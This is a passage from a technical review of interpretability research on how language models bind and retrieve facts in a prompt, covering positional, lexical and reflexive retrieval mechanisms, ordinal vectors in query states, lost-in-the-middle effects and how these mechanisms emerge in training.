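| Reflexive | A pointer to the answer word, "pie" | That word, wherever it stands | pie |
| None of these | Nothing the model uses | The food Tim loves | tea |

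The earlier simple patch, which switched the question from Ann to Bob, could not separate these three mechanisms because they all predicted "jam". Here, Ann and the pie each appear at different positions in the two prompts. A model that still finds one of them after the patch must be using a record that doesn't depend on position. A model that answers "jam" is using the position, even though someone else now occupies it.

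### Why a model needs a direct pointer

The lexical mechanism works for "What does Tim love?" because "tea" comes after "Tim" and can attend to it. The activation at "tea" can therefore contain Tim's name, and attention from the last token can select the food whose activation contains that name.

The question "Who loves tea?" is harder to answer. The answer token is "Tim", which comes before "tea" and can't attend to it. Because of this, no name in the list is marked with "tea", and a search for one would fail. The model could still use the order of mention, but if order is unreliable, it needs another way to use content.

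The reflexive mechanism solves this with a pointer to "Tim", which the model copies onto "tea" while processing the list. The "tea" token in the question then retrieves the pointer from the earlier "tea" and passes it to the last token, where the model uses it to find "Tim".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked this path in Gemma-2-2b by blocking attention between chosen tokens. When the answer came before the queried word in the prompt, they stopped the word in the question from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after it. Blocking this in layers 8 to 12 cut accuracy to 6%. When the answer came last, they stopped the word in the question from attending to any entity in the list, at any layer, and accuracy was still 90%. In that case the model can use the word in the question without first fetching anything from the list.

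In the four-fact test, "pie" is both the reflexive prediction and the right answer to the second prompt, so the copied activation might have held the word "pie" rather than a pointer to it. To distinguish these possibilities, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that Ann loves cod, a food absent from the original prompt. If the activation held the answer, the model should now say "cod", whereas a pointer to "cod" would have nothing to refer to in the original prompt.

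At the layer used in the main tests, Gemma-2-2b did not give the absent word, although it had often given the reflexive answer when that word was present. It instead relied on order, naming an entity at or near the matching place. Patching one layer later did make it give the absent word, so the model does not simply avoid words missing from its prompt.

The control shows that the activation can't yet produce the word by itself, but not what the pointer consists of. The pointer to "pie" can't be just a record of place, because it came from a prompt where "pie" was second and still led to "pie" in third place. It may be a description of the word that attention can match but the output layer can't yet decode. Such a description would still work after any reordering of the facts.

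### What determines the answer in a list of twenty

The main experiments used twenty groups of two or three entities each, such as a musician, a genre and an instrument. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine on two tasks, one about objects in boxes and one about musicians. They tested Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-7b on all ten tasks, whose topics included laboratory experiments, sports and Python dictionaries.

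When the copied activation came from a question about the first or last group, the model's answer almost always followed the positional mechanism. For groups in the middle, this mechanism accounted for only about 20% of answers, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms accounted for many of the others. As the argument about reading order predicts, the reflexive mechanism dominated when the answer came first in its group, the lexical mechanism dominated when it came last, and both contributed when it was in the middle. The pattern was similar across models and tasks, though in the Qwen family the positional mechanism grew stronger with model size.

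The 20% understates the influence of order because it counts only answers from exactly the predicted place, which random guessing would hit 5% of the time. Many of the unexplained answers came from nearby groups and became rarer with distance. A patch pointing to the tenth group might produce the answer from the ninth or the twelfth. The model evidently represented the place only approximately.

A weak positional mechanism in the middle of the list also doesn't mean that models fail there. The patch makes the mechanisms point to different facts, whereas in an unedited prompt they all point to the same one. When the researchers made the positional mechanism agree with the content-based mechanism that mattered most, Gemma-2-2b consistently gave the answer both pointed to.

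If we move Ann's fact from first to tenth in a list of twenty, the model will probably still name the right food, so the binding survives the move. The way the model retrieves the food changes, though, because it could use order alone when the fact was first but depends much more on Ann's name when the fact is tenth.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the test with every list length from 3 to 20 in two models and found that the positional mechanism got weaker in the middle as the list grew. Similarly, probes could easily identify the positions of the first and last groups from the activations, but the middle groups overlapped, more so in longer lists.

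The researchers also looked for these signals in the list itself, where the model stores the facts, by copying the activations at the box names from one prompt into another. To test for the positional signal, the second prompt stated the same facts in a different order, much as in the test by Prakash and colleagues. To test for the lexical and reflexive signals, it kept the boxes in order but swapped their objects. In Gemma-2-2b, the positional and lexical signals affected the answer through these tokens at layers 12 to 19, and the reflexive signal did so at layers 6 to 12. The activation at a box name therefore contains records of both the fact's position and its content, and only the position record has to change when the fact moves.

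In another check, the results were the same when the wording of each group was drawn at random from twelve phrasings, such as "is stored in box" and "ended up in box". Because the phrasings differ in length, the tenth group's starting token index varied between prompts, so the unchanged results are mild evidence that the positional mechanism follows order and not an exact token index.

### A formula for the mixture

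Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula that predicts the model's answer after a patch. Let i_P, i_L and i_R be the places in the original list that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. In the four-fact example, these are 2, 1 and 3. The formula gives the answer in group i the score

`Y_i = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ(i_P)²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] · 1{i = i_R}`

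N is a bell curve centred on i_P, so the first term, weighted by w_pos, favours the place the positional mechanism points to and, to a lesser degree, its neighbours. 1{i = i_L} is 1 for the group the lexical mechanism points to and 0 for every other group, so the second term adds a spike at that group only. The third term does the same for the reflexive mechanism. The heights of the spikes, w_lex and w_ref, can differ from place to place.

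The width of the bell curve also depends on the place. With n groups in the list,

`σ(i_P) = α (i_P/n)² + β (i_P/n) + γ`

For n = 20, the formula has 44 parameters: one positional weight, twenty lexical weights, twenty reflexive weights, and α, β and γ. The researchers ran 150 patches for each of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R, averaged the model's probabilities within each combination, and fitted the parameters to 70% of these averages. In the fitted formula, the bell curve is narrow at the start of the list, wide in the middle and narrower again towards the end.

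A similarity score based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence measures the fit. The score is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap. The table shows scores for Gemma-2-2b on the music task, averaged over questions about the first, second and third entity in a group.

| Prediction | Similarity |
|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.95 |
| All three, with the bell curve replaced by a spike at i_P | 0.85 |
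| Bell curve only | 0.76 |
| Lexical and reflexive spikes only | 0.67 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.50 |
| Spike at i_P only | 0.44 |

The last row represents what the researchers call the prevailing view, that models retrieve facts purely by position. It does worse than a uniform guess, partly because it puts all the probability on one place. If a model gives the exact place a probability of 0.2, this prediction scores 0.39 wherever the remaining 0.8 lies. A bell curve that ignores content scores 0.76 for Gemma and 0.83 for Qwen2.5-7b on this task. So the comparison of 0.95 with 0.44 mostly shows that the positional signal is imprecise. The rise from 0.76 to 0.95 is a better measure of what content adds in Gemma.

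The score of 0.95 describes averages over 150 runs, so it doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers. It also doesn't show whether the model combines all three mechanisms in each run or uses different ones in different runs. The score covers only the twenty candidate answers and excludes any other word the model might produce.

The formula suggests what happens when a fact moves in an unedited prompt. All three mechanisms then point to the same place k, and the right answer leads its neighbour by

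`Y_k − Y_(k+1) = w_pos · [N(0) − N(1)] + w_lex[k] + w_ref[k]`

where N(0) is the height of the bell curve at its centre and N(1) its height one place away. To illustrate, if σ is 0.5, the bracket equals 0.69. If σ is 3, it falls to 0.007, because a wide curve is low and almost flat near its centre. Moving a fact from a sharp place to a blurred one can therefore remove nearly all of the lead that comes from order. The answer stays right as long as the lexical and reflexive terms are large enough.

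### More text or more facts

Real prompts rarely state twenty facts in a row, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested Gemma-2-2b on the boxes task with filler sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups. They used up to 500 tokens in each gap and about 10,000 in the whole prompt. The filler doesn't change the order in which the groups are mentioned.

Adding filler hardly changed the mix of mechanisms at first, even when it made the prompt ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, while the positional mechanism and the answers scattered around it increased slightly. Positional information also became less precise, especially for early facts. At 10,000 tokens, the model had almost no positional information about groups in the first half of the list, except for the first group.

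So extra text between facts does little harm to the stored links at moderate lengths. But if the original and second prompts contain equal amounts of filler, the test can't show whether the model counts facts or tokens, because the tenth group has about the same token index in both.

The breakdown at 10,000 tokens may also have causes specific to this model. Such a prompt exceeds Gemma 2's context window, which Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) list as 8K tokens in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*. In half of Gemma 2's layers, according to Enouen and Galhotra, each token can attend only to a window of 4,096 tokens. In those layers, tokens in the question can't attend directly to the first half of the list, which is where positional information disappeared. The result might therefore be different in a model without such windows.

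Adding facts also makes a prompt longer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether length explains why the middle gets weaker as lists grow. They padded lists of 3 to 19 groups with filler until they were as long as a list of 20. Each padded list behaved much like the unpadded list with the same number of groups, so the number of facts mattered more than length, at least in this range. A list of twenty short facts is only a few hundred tokens long, so the result doesn't contradict the changes seen with thousands of tokens of filler.

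Moving a fact past other facts therefore matters more than moving it past plain text. Moving Ann's sentence after nine other people's sentences should make the model's representation of her place in the list less precise, while moving it after a descriptive paragraph with the same number of tokens should leave that representation precise.

Adding bindings also makes recall itself less accurate. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, varied the number of bindings separately from the amount of distracting text. Of the twelve models they measured most closely, all with up to 3 billion parameters, eleven recalled a single binding at least 91% of the time, but recall fell as they added more. The number of bindings at which recall had fallen halfway to chance grew roughly as the 0.82 power of the parameter count. *Unable to Forget* (2025) reports that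 retrieval declines steadily as interfering information increases, independently of total input length, in models from 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters.

### Does this explain poor recall from the middle of a prompt?

Language models often use information from the middle of a long prompt less well than information from the beginning or end. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) traces this finding to Liu and colleagues, who in 2023 varied the relevant document's position among other documents and found a U-shaped accuracy curve in GPT-3.5 and Claude. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that their results might explain this pattern. If the lexical mechanism weakens in a long prompt while the model's positional information is already imprecise, the model has no reliable way to find a fact in the middle.

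Recent models no longer show the effect in the simplest tests. McKinnon (2025), in *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit*, hid twenty invented facts at even intervals in the script of the television series *Friends*. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered all 26 questions about them, even when the prompt filled 92% of its context limit. But each question had only one matching fact, such as Monica's favourite ice cream, and there were no competing facts. The model could answer by matching content alone, so the result fits the proposed explanation but doesn't test the part about blurred places.

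On harder tasks, accuracy still varies with position. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark tested on models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, found the lowest accuracy in the middle on tasks involving words or paragraphs. When the task was to restore a missing sentence, most models did best in the middle, which the paper attributes to superficial cues. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) found a dip in the middle for user histories of around 400,000 tokens or more, in every combination of model and memory setting. Accuracy recovered for the oldest information, but this is hard to interpret because later events had probably repeated much of it. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews other studies and concludes that the shape and strength of the bias depend on the model, the prompt length and the task.

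Prompt length relative to the context window seems to matter too. Veseli and colleagues placed a short relevant text at the start, middle or end of unrelated text, and tested open models with windows from 8K to 128K tokens. When the prompt filled no more than half the window, accuracy was lowest with the relevant text in the middle. In longer prompts, accuracy with the text at the start dropped to the level of the middle or below, so models did better the closer the text was to the end.

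This partly resembles the filler experiment, where early facts lost most of their positional information and late ones kept more. But Gemma-2-2b still represented the position of the very first group precisely, whereas Veseli and colleagues found that accuracy collapsed there. Their relevant texts also contained only two to four statements. The positional mechanism works well in lists that short, so competition among many facts probably didn't cause the dip they found, unless the unrelated text supplied competing facts.

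Token distance is a rival explanation. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Ping and colleagues (2026) left the text in its original order but changed the position numbers in RoPE's fast coordinate pairs. They counted each irrelevant word as less than one position, which brought relevant sentences closer to the question. On a benchmark where question and evidence share few words, average accuracy rose by 9.0 to 17.6 percentage points in four models. The method also helped models find one key among many similar ones, raising Granite-3.3-8B's accuracy from 66.0% to 85.1%. Results on ordinary question answering hardly changed.

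The order of mention stayed the same throughout, so a better record of that order can't be the direct cause of these gains. But the shorter distance may not be the only cause, because the method also gave long stretches of irrelevant text almost the same position, which may have made that text less distracting.

Training offers another explanation, compatible with the one Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) describes models trained from scratch to recall lists. Models trained to recall the whole list did so almost perfectly at every position. Also training them to recall only the most recent items produced a U-shaped curve. A similar mixture of demands could explain why models learn to represent the ends of a list more sharply than its middle.

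The blur may not be a fixed limit either. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found a similar spread in Gemma models, where removing an object from one box in the text also had effects on other boxes. The spread largely disappeared when the prompt included two solved examples. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) applied the same patching method to models trained on lists of objects and found that training with images shifted them from positional to content-based retrieval. It also found that positional retrieval tends to break down in prompts longer than those used in training.

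The proposed link is therefore plausible for prompts with many similar facts, but the direct evidence for it comes from one small model. The filler experiment measured which mechanism a patch activated, not whether the model answered unedited questions correctly. A proper test would make both measurements on the same long prompts. If the explanation is right, the middle facts that a model gets wrong should have weaker lexical and reflexive signals than those it gets right, and strengthening these signals should correct the errors.

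## Order of mention against token distance: editing the model's state after the question

In lists of twenty facts, Gur-Arieh and colleagues measured how much a fact's place affects the answer, but their patches didn't show whether models find that place by counting facts or tokens. Zhou tested these two possibilities against each other by changing a single activation after the question. The main tests use the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B.

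### Switching the question

Suppose a prompt states "Ann eats jam. Bob eats rice." and then asks what Ann eats. The *query state* is the activation at the last token of this prompt after a chosen layer. By then the model has processed both facts and the question but has not started its answer. If we run the prompt again with a question about Bob and subtract the first query state from the second, we get the change from asking about Bob instead of Ann.

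In a single prompt, that change could reflect the names, the foods or the order of the facts. Zhou averages it over many prompts with different names and foods, so that anything specific to one prompt mostly cancels. The average is the *ordinal vector*. With h(C, p) for the query state when the question after context C is about the p-th fact, it is

`v(p→p') = mean over C of [h(C, p') − h(C, p)]`

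The hypothesis introduced earlier can now be written as a formula for the query state at some layer:

`h(C, p) = c_C + a_p + ε`

Here c_C is the offset specific to the prompt, a_p is the *fact address*, a vector for the p-th place that is the same in all prompts, and ε is a small error. Under the same hypothesis, later layers use the address to find a fact and take the answer from that fact, so the context alone determines the answer's content.

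The formula shows why swapping the facts should reverse the change. In the original prompt, switching the question from Ann to Bob changes the state by

`(c_C + a_2) − (c_C + a_1) = a_2 − a_1`

If Bob's sentence comes first, in a context C', the same switch gives

`(c_C' + a_1) − (c_C' + a_2) = −(a_2 − a_1)`

The two changes should therefore have a cosine of −1. If the query state recorded the name instead, the switch would have the same effect in both prompts, and the cosine would be +1.

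The cosine between the vectors from the two arrangements was −0.93 in Qwen, −0.82 in Gemma and −0.85 in Llama. Suppose each vector has one part that reverses with the facts and another, at right angles to it, that stays the same. If the constant part makes up a share s of the squared length, the cosine is s − (1 − s), or 2s − 1. The constant part then accounts for 3.5% of the squared length in Qwen, 9% in Gemma and 7.5% in Llama.

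The high cosines reported earlier for Qwen and Llama, and Gemma's mean cosine of 0.88, show that the changes in individual prompts were close to the average. Averaging is therefore unlikely to have hidden a larger contribution from the names by cancelling the differences between particular names. Eleven other models gave the same signs, although the reversal was much weaker in the base (not instruction-tuned) version of Gemma-3-4B (−0.44).

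With four facts per prompt, order of mention explained 66% of the variance between the states for different questions in Qwen, 29% in Gemma and 49% in Llama. To test the effect of names fairly, Zhou also compared prompts that contained the same four people in different orders. After the first layer, the person named in the question explained at least 93% of the variance. At the layers used for the main edits (20 in Qwen, 22 in Gemma and 15 in Llama), the person explained at most 2%, and adding the person to a prediction based on order improved it by only 2 to 10 percentage points. The query state appears to encode the person's name in early layers and the person's place in the order of mention in later ones.

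Gemma's figure is low partly because its query state at layer 22 already reflects the requested food. In prompts with fixed names, the requested food explained 43% of the variance, while order explained 22%.

### Sending the question to another fact

To see whether the address affects the answer, Zhou added ordinal vectors to query states in new prompts. These prompts state four facts, because with two, anything that dislodged the right answer might produce the other one. If the prompt begins "Ann eats jam. Bob eats rice." and asks about Ann, adding v(1→2) should change the answer from "jam" to "rice", although the vector comes from prompts that contain neither Bob nor rice. According to the hypothesis,

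`c_C + a_1 + (a_2 − a_1) = c_C + a_2`

which is the state that a question about Bob would have produced. The table shows how often the model gave exactly the intended food, over 12,288 cases per model.

| Edit to the query state | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the ordinal vector | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
| Add a random direction of the same length | At most 0.01% | At most 0.01% | At most 0.01% |
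| Insert the same prompt's state for the intended question | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.9% |

The last row gives the ceiling, which is how far changing this one activation can move the answer. Llama's ceiling is high, so its query state can strongly affect the answer. Its success rate with the shared ordinal vector is low because that vector captures less of what Llama uses.

The vector also depends on the facts in the prompt. Zhou computed similar vectors from prompts that listed the names in order without saying what anyone ate, and these produced the intended answer in at most 3.9% of cases. Vectors from prompts with facts, scaled to the same length, produced it in 71.3% of cases in Qwen and 41.7% in Gemma, but only 10.3% in Llama.

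Replacing the whole query state with one from another prompt worked better than adding an ordinal vector. If the other prompt asks about its third fact, the model should give the third food in the original prompt. Replacement succeeded in 80.9%, 72.0% and 51.3% of cases in Qwen, Gemma and Llama, while adding ordinal vectors succeeded in 55.5%, 44.3% and 25.8% on the same prompts. Replacement may work better because adding a vector leaves traces of the original name in the state, so the lexical mechanism can still favour the original fact.

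These success rates show that an address is often enough to select a fact. They don't show that order is the model's only way to find one, because the receiving prompt lacks the names and foods from the other prompt, so retrieval by name or by a direct pointer would find nothing. The tests also don't measure how much the model relies on the address when a name is available too.

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* found a similar signal in CodeLlama-13B, using lists of boxes followed by instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1". It patched in the last token's activation from a prompt with the sentences shuffled and all the objects replaced. In the middle layers, this made the model name objects from its own prompt at the places indicated by the patched activation. The directions that encoded an object's place in the initial list worked equally well for an object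 added by a later instruction. The model therefore seems to encode place in the same way for both kinds of sentence, even though it uses largely different attention heads to bind their objects to boxes.

### Two people in one fact

Zhou used the prompts mentioned earlier, which include two-person facts, to separate the order of facts from the order of names. In "Ann and Bob eat jam. Cal eats rice. Dee eats figs. Eve eats soup.", Cal is the third person named but is in the second fact.

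Suppose the question is about Cal and we want to move the answer to the fourth place. If the model counts facts, the query state starts at address 2, and adding v(2→4) should produce "soup", the food in the fourth fact. If it counts names, the state starts at address 3, and adding v(3→4) should produce "figs", because Dee is the fourth person.

Vectors chosen by the order of facts produced the predicted food in 65.3% of cases in Qwen, 34.0% in Gemma and 12.1% in Llama. Vectors chosen by the order of names never did in any of the three models, and mostly left the answer unchanged. This is what we should expect if the model counts facts. Cal's state plus v(3→4) is then

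`c_C + a_2 + a_4 − a_3`

which is not the address of any fact. It stays near a_2 if a_3 and a_4 are close together.

When the two orders differed, the unedited query state was also closer to the average state for the fact's place than to the one for the name's place, in 99.2% of questions for Qwen and 96.2% for both Gemma and Llama. With this result, the evidence for Llama is much stronger than the 12.1% alone.

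Because each fact in the test has exactly one food, a model that counted foods would give the same results as one that counted facts. Prompts starting with "Ann eats jam and rice" could distinguish the two, since the next person's food would be the third food but in the second fact.

### Which vector works after a move

The most direct test of moving facts uses two people and two relations. The original order might be "Ann eats jam. Ann carries rice. Bob eats figs. Bob carries soup." Changing the question from what Ann eats to what Bob eats changes the fact that answers it from the first to the third, so the matching vector is v(1→3).

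Now we rearrange the same facts as "Ann eats jam. Bob carries soup. Ann carries rice. Bob eats figs." Both questions are unchanged, but Bob's figs are now in the fourth fact. If v(1→3) represents a switch from Ann to Bob, it should still produce "figs". If it represents a change of position from the first fact to the third, we need v(1→4) instead.

Zhou compared these choices in two new arrangements. The table shows how often switching the person produced the intended food.

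| Edit in the rearranged prompt | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector for the same two questions in the original order | 9.0% | 17.6% | 6.2% |
| Vector for the facts' new places | 69.7% | 40.8% | 15.7% |
| Vector estimated afresh from prompts in the new order | 80.9% | 61.1% | 16.4% |
| Same prompt's state for the intended question | 90.2% | 79.2% | 29.8% |

Choosing the vector by the new places clearly helps in all three models. In Gemma, a newly estimated vector helps much more, so the change in its state must depend on more than the two places. Llama's ceiling is only 29.8%, which means replacing the query state often fails to redirect the answer in these prompts. For switches from eating to carrying, Llama's ceiling fell to 11.8% and no vector had much effect, so that part of the test provides little evidence about how Llama addresses facts.

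These prompts also allow a test of whether the state combines a code for the person with a code for the relation. If it simply added the two, then switching the person would have the same effect whichever relation the question named, and the contrast

`I = h(Bob, carries) − h(Bob, eats) − h(Ann, carries) + h(Ann, eats)`

would be zero. With fact addresses in the original order, the contrast is instead

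`I = a_4 − a_3 − a_2 + a_1`

The contrast is zero only if the step from the third address to the fourth equals the step from the first to the second. In held-out prompts, the mean cosine between the measured and predicted contrasts was 0.47 in Qwen, 0.38 in Gemma and 0.46 in Llama. Shuffling the order labels reduced the mean cosine to −0.02. The agreement is far above chance, but the predictions leave much of the contrast unexplained.

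The grid that Dai and colleagues found for entities and relations would also predict a contrast of zero if it were perfectly regular. The two findings needn't conflict, because the grid came mainly from activations at the attributes in a story, while this contrast comes from the token after a question.

### Ten extra tokens in two places

The earlier ordering ID datasets with filler changed either no fact's distance or only the first fact's, so they didn't fully separate order from token distance. Zhou put filler between facts, lengthened some of the facts, or put a paragraph before the question. The ordinal vectors applied to these prompts came from prompts with uniform facts.

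In this invented example with simplified token counts, the facts are "Ann eats the jam. Bob eats the rice. Cal eats the figs. Dee eats the soup." and the question is "What does Ann eat?" The question and each fact have five tokens, counting punctuation. We then insert ten filler tokens after Ann's fact and ten after Cal's. We measure distance from each food to the final question mark.

| Food | Token index, uniform prompt | Distance, uniform prompt | Token index with filler | Distance with filler |
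|---|---|---|---|---|
| jam | 3 | 21 | 3 | 41 |
| rice | 8 | 16 | 18 | 26 |
| figs | 13 | 11 | 23 | 21 |
| soup | 18 | 6 | 38 | 6 |

We take v(1→3) from uniform prompts and add it to the query state in the prompt with filler. If the vector encodes a shift from the first fact to the third, the model should answer "figs".

If it means "go to the fact about 11 tokens back" (the absolute distance rule), the answer should be "soup", because soup's distance of 6 is closer to 11 than figs' distance of 21.

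The vector might also encode a relative distance rule, "go to a fact 10 tokens nearer to the question", since the step from jam to figs was 21 − 11 = 10 tokens in the uniform prompt. Jam is now at distance 41, so this rule leads to 31, and the food closest to that distance is rice, at 26.

Zhou fixed both rules before running the test and counted only edits for which order and distance predicted different facts, neither of which was the original. Answers followed order more often than absolute distance, by 72.1 percentage points in Qwen, 58.9 in Gemma and 28.4 in Llama. The margins over relative distance were 60.7, 65.2 and 17.6 points.

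The comparison counts against token index as well as relative distance. Within one prompt, moving ten tokens closer to the question means moving ten tokens further from the start, so a vector that added ten to a stored index would also lead to "rice" in our example.

These figures are leads, not success rates. Across the eight versions of the prompts, the vector produced the intended answer in 48% to 71% of cases in Qwen, 47% to 55% in Gemma and 12% to 28% in Llama, so Llama's lead is smaller partly because the vector rarely changes its answer. Llama's unedited states give clearer evidence. Order of mention explained 41% of their variance, whereas a prediction based on token distance did worse than predicting no difference between questions.

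Filler would not change a ranking of facts by distance, because that ranking is just their order counted from the end. To test whether the models count from the start or the end, Zhou cut eight-fact lists short after two to seven facts. If a model counted from the end, removing later facts would change the addresses of earlier ones. But the vector from the first address to each of the others kept its direction, with a median cosine of 0.99, except for small deviations at the last fact. The gaps between addresses also depended on the number of preceding facts, not the number that followed. Adding a fact to the end of a prompt should therefore leave the earlier addresses nearly unchanged, while adding one at the beginning should shift them all by one place.

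### Why the first fact is easiest to reach

In the eight-fact lists, later addresses lay closer together. The distance between the seventh and eighth addresses was 0.44 times the distance between the first and second in Qwen, 0.13 times in Gemma and 0.25 times in Llama.

Crowding should cause errors if later layers select the fact whose address is nearest to the query state. Suppose the state misses its intended address by random noise with standard deviation σ in every direction, and the nearest other address is at distance d. The model confuses these two when the noise towards the other address exceeds d/2. With Q(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x, the success rate in a list of n facts lies between

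`1 − (n − 1) Q(d/2σ)` and `1 − Q(d/2σ)`

The lower bound allows for errors towards each of the other n − 1 addresses. The success rate is at most 97.7% if d is 4σ and 84.1% if d is 2σ.

Once average differences between models were removed, distance to the nearest address explained 82% of the variation in how often ordinal vectors reached a fact. Qwen reached the first fact in 82% to 95% of cases, depending on list length. Success fell towards the middle of the list and usually rose slightly at the last fact. Averaged over all positions, Qwen's rate fell from 75.6% with four facts to 33.7% with eight, and Llama's fell from 20.1% to 7.2%.

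This offers a geometric explanation for why Gur-Arieh and colleagues found middle positions imprecise in longer lists. But it is only a correlation, because spacing and order of mention changed together, and the first fact could be easy to reach for some other reason. An experiment could test this by moving two addresses further apart while leaving the facts in place.

Ordinary recall errors can show the same advantage for early facts. In a regression on seven models, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that a fact's place in the list predicted errors, which were least common for early facts. They found no drop in errors at the end of the list, but their prompts had 256 tokens of unrelated text between the facts and the question.

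### A few layers where the address is shared

Ordinal vectors work only in some layers. In early layers, even inserting the state for the intended question has no effect, presumably because later layers can still get the original name from the other question tokens. In Gemma, the vector succeeded in 44.3% of cases at layer 22 and in none at layer 23, although the ceiling at layer 23 was still 96%.

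What replaces the address depends on how close the model is to answering. At layer 23 in Gemma, inserting a state from another prompt made the model begin with the first token of that prompt's answer in 67.0% of cases. At a later layer, inserting a state from a question whose answer was "baked trout" made the model write "baked apple crumble", adding the inserted word to a food from its own prompt. The state had evidently changed from encoding where to look to encoding which word comes next. In the stories about what Carla believes, the state likewise held a pointer to a drink's place before it held the drink itself.

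Llama has an intermediate stage from layer 17 to layer 21, where ordinal vectors succeeded in less than 1% of cases, but whole states from other prompts still selected the fact at the matching place in 30% to 36%. The state still contained the address, but the difference between two addresses was no longer the same in all prompts. So an ordinal vector's failure at one layer is weak evidence that a model doesn't use order.

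### From lists to paragraphs

The main tests use short lists with one repeated verb, where order is unusually easy to track. Zhou also wrote paragraphs that state the same kinds of facts with varied verbs, separate them with unrelated sentences, and sometimes mention the food before the person. Ordinal vectors from the lists, applied unchanged to these paragraphs, succeeded in 44.5% of cases in Qwen, 42.4% in Gemma and 14.0% in Llama. On lists with the same people and foods, the rates were 80.5%, 52.2% and 29.3%.

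The edits still worked in paragraphs, so the models probably don't count every sentence, since the unrelated ones would have shifted the count. But Qwen's success rate fell by almost half. Using vectors from paragraphs instead didn't help, so the loss isn't due to a separate set of addresses for prose. Order also explained less of the variance in paragraphs (45%, 23% and 33%), so names and other content may play a larger part in guiding retrieval there. The paragraphs were at most 87 words long, so the test doesn't cover long documents.

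Larger models don't appear to depend more on order. In six Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, success ranged from 34.6% to 84.1% with no upward trend.

### How early training produces the address

Zhou repeated the tests on saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) puts the full training run at 4.05 trillion tokens. The table shows some of the ten checkpoints. The last three columns come from layer 16, the layer chosen for the finished model.

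| Training tokens | Cosine when facts are reversed | Highest variance explained by order | Correct answers, no edit | Intended answer with ordinal vector | Intended answer with random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | +0.98 | 0% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 17 billion | +0.25 | 29% | 24.9% | 16.3% | 16.0% |
| 42 billion | −0.61 | 52% | 50.0% | 25.1% | 14.6% |
| 210 billion | −0.74 | 74% | 67.4% | 50.1% | 9.3% |
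| 3.9 trillion | −0.59 | 66% | 89.2% | 14.6% | 2.5% |
| Finished model | −0.78 | 71% | 92.4% | 33.1% | 1.8% |

After 5 billion training tokens, changing the question from one person to another changes the model's state in almost the same way whichever fact comes first. By 42 billion tokens, about 1% of the full run, swapping the order of the facts reverses that change in state. Zhou describes this as a shift from organizing questions by name to organizing them by order.

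The model almost never answers correctly in the early stage, so it may not yet have a working system for finding facts by name. The cosine would be the same if the state only reflected which name the question contained. At 17 billion tokens, order already explains 29% of the variance, but the model answers no better than guessing among the four foods. The model therefore represents the order before it can use it.

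The causal effect develops less steadily than the geometry. At layer 16, the ordinal vector worked best after 210 billion training tokens and then got worse, partly because the set of layers that share the address changed during training. At 3.9 trillion tokens, no tested layer met Zhou's threshold for a shared address. A shared address reappeared after the final stage of training, which used higher-quality text. These results come from one training run, so the timing may differ in other models.

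Experiments with small networks suggest why training might favour such a code. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained networks from scratch on inputs like "Ann kind Bob tall Bob", where the answer is "tall". They changed the state at the final name by subtracting the average state for questions about the first pair and adding the average state for questions about the second. In networks trained on a large vocabulary, this always switched the answer to the other pair. With a vocabulary of only five words, it did so in 23% of cases. The rate also fell to 44% when each training word appeared only as a name or only as an attribute.

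Varied training data apparently makes it harder for a network to rely on particular words. But every pair in these inputs is two tokens long and occupies one of two fixed positions, so the networks could have learned token positions instead of order. The edit worked just as well in a network without attention that receives the whole input as one long vector. That network has separate weights for each position, so it doesn't need to count facts.

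### The question's state and the stored fact

Zhou's edits all change the activation after the question, not the activations at "Ann" or "jam" in the list, where the model stores the link. The tests imply that moving Ann's sentence from first to second place changes the state after "What does Ann eat?" from a_1 to a_2. This shows that how the model looks up a fact depends on order, but it doesn't show whether the stored activations change in the same way.

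Indirect evidence suggests that the stored facts carry order labels. An ordinal vector from prompts with other names and foods can select the right fact in a new prompt. The stored facts must therefore differ by place in a way that is similar across prompts and that later layers can match with the query state. Apparent token distance could have provided that difference, since RoPE rotates keys, but the tests with filler make this unlikely. An order label stored with each fact is the best remaining candidate. The experiments that patched activations at drinks and box names in the context support this explanation more directly.

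Editing queries and keys separately would test both sides of the match. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) does this for a group of attention heads in Gemma-9B. One edit leaves the query unchanged and changes the binding IDs in the keys at the boxes, the objects or both. If the heads match IDs, their attention should move to whichever fact now has the query's ID. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) separates the part of the keys that carries order from the part that carries the words, and edits either or both.

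The distinction matters for explaining errors. Ravulapalli and Chadha show that recall rates alone can't tell whether a model has lost a fact or failed to find it. If a model stores a fact with probability s, finds a stored fact with probability a, and otherwise guesses with success rate b, its recall is

`b + (1 − b) s a`

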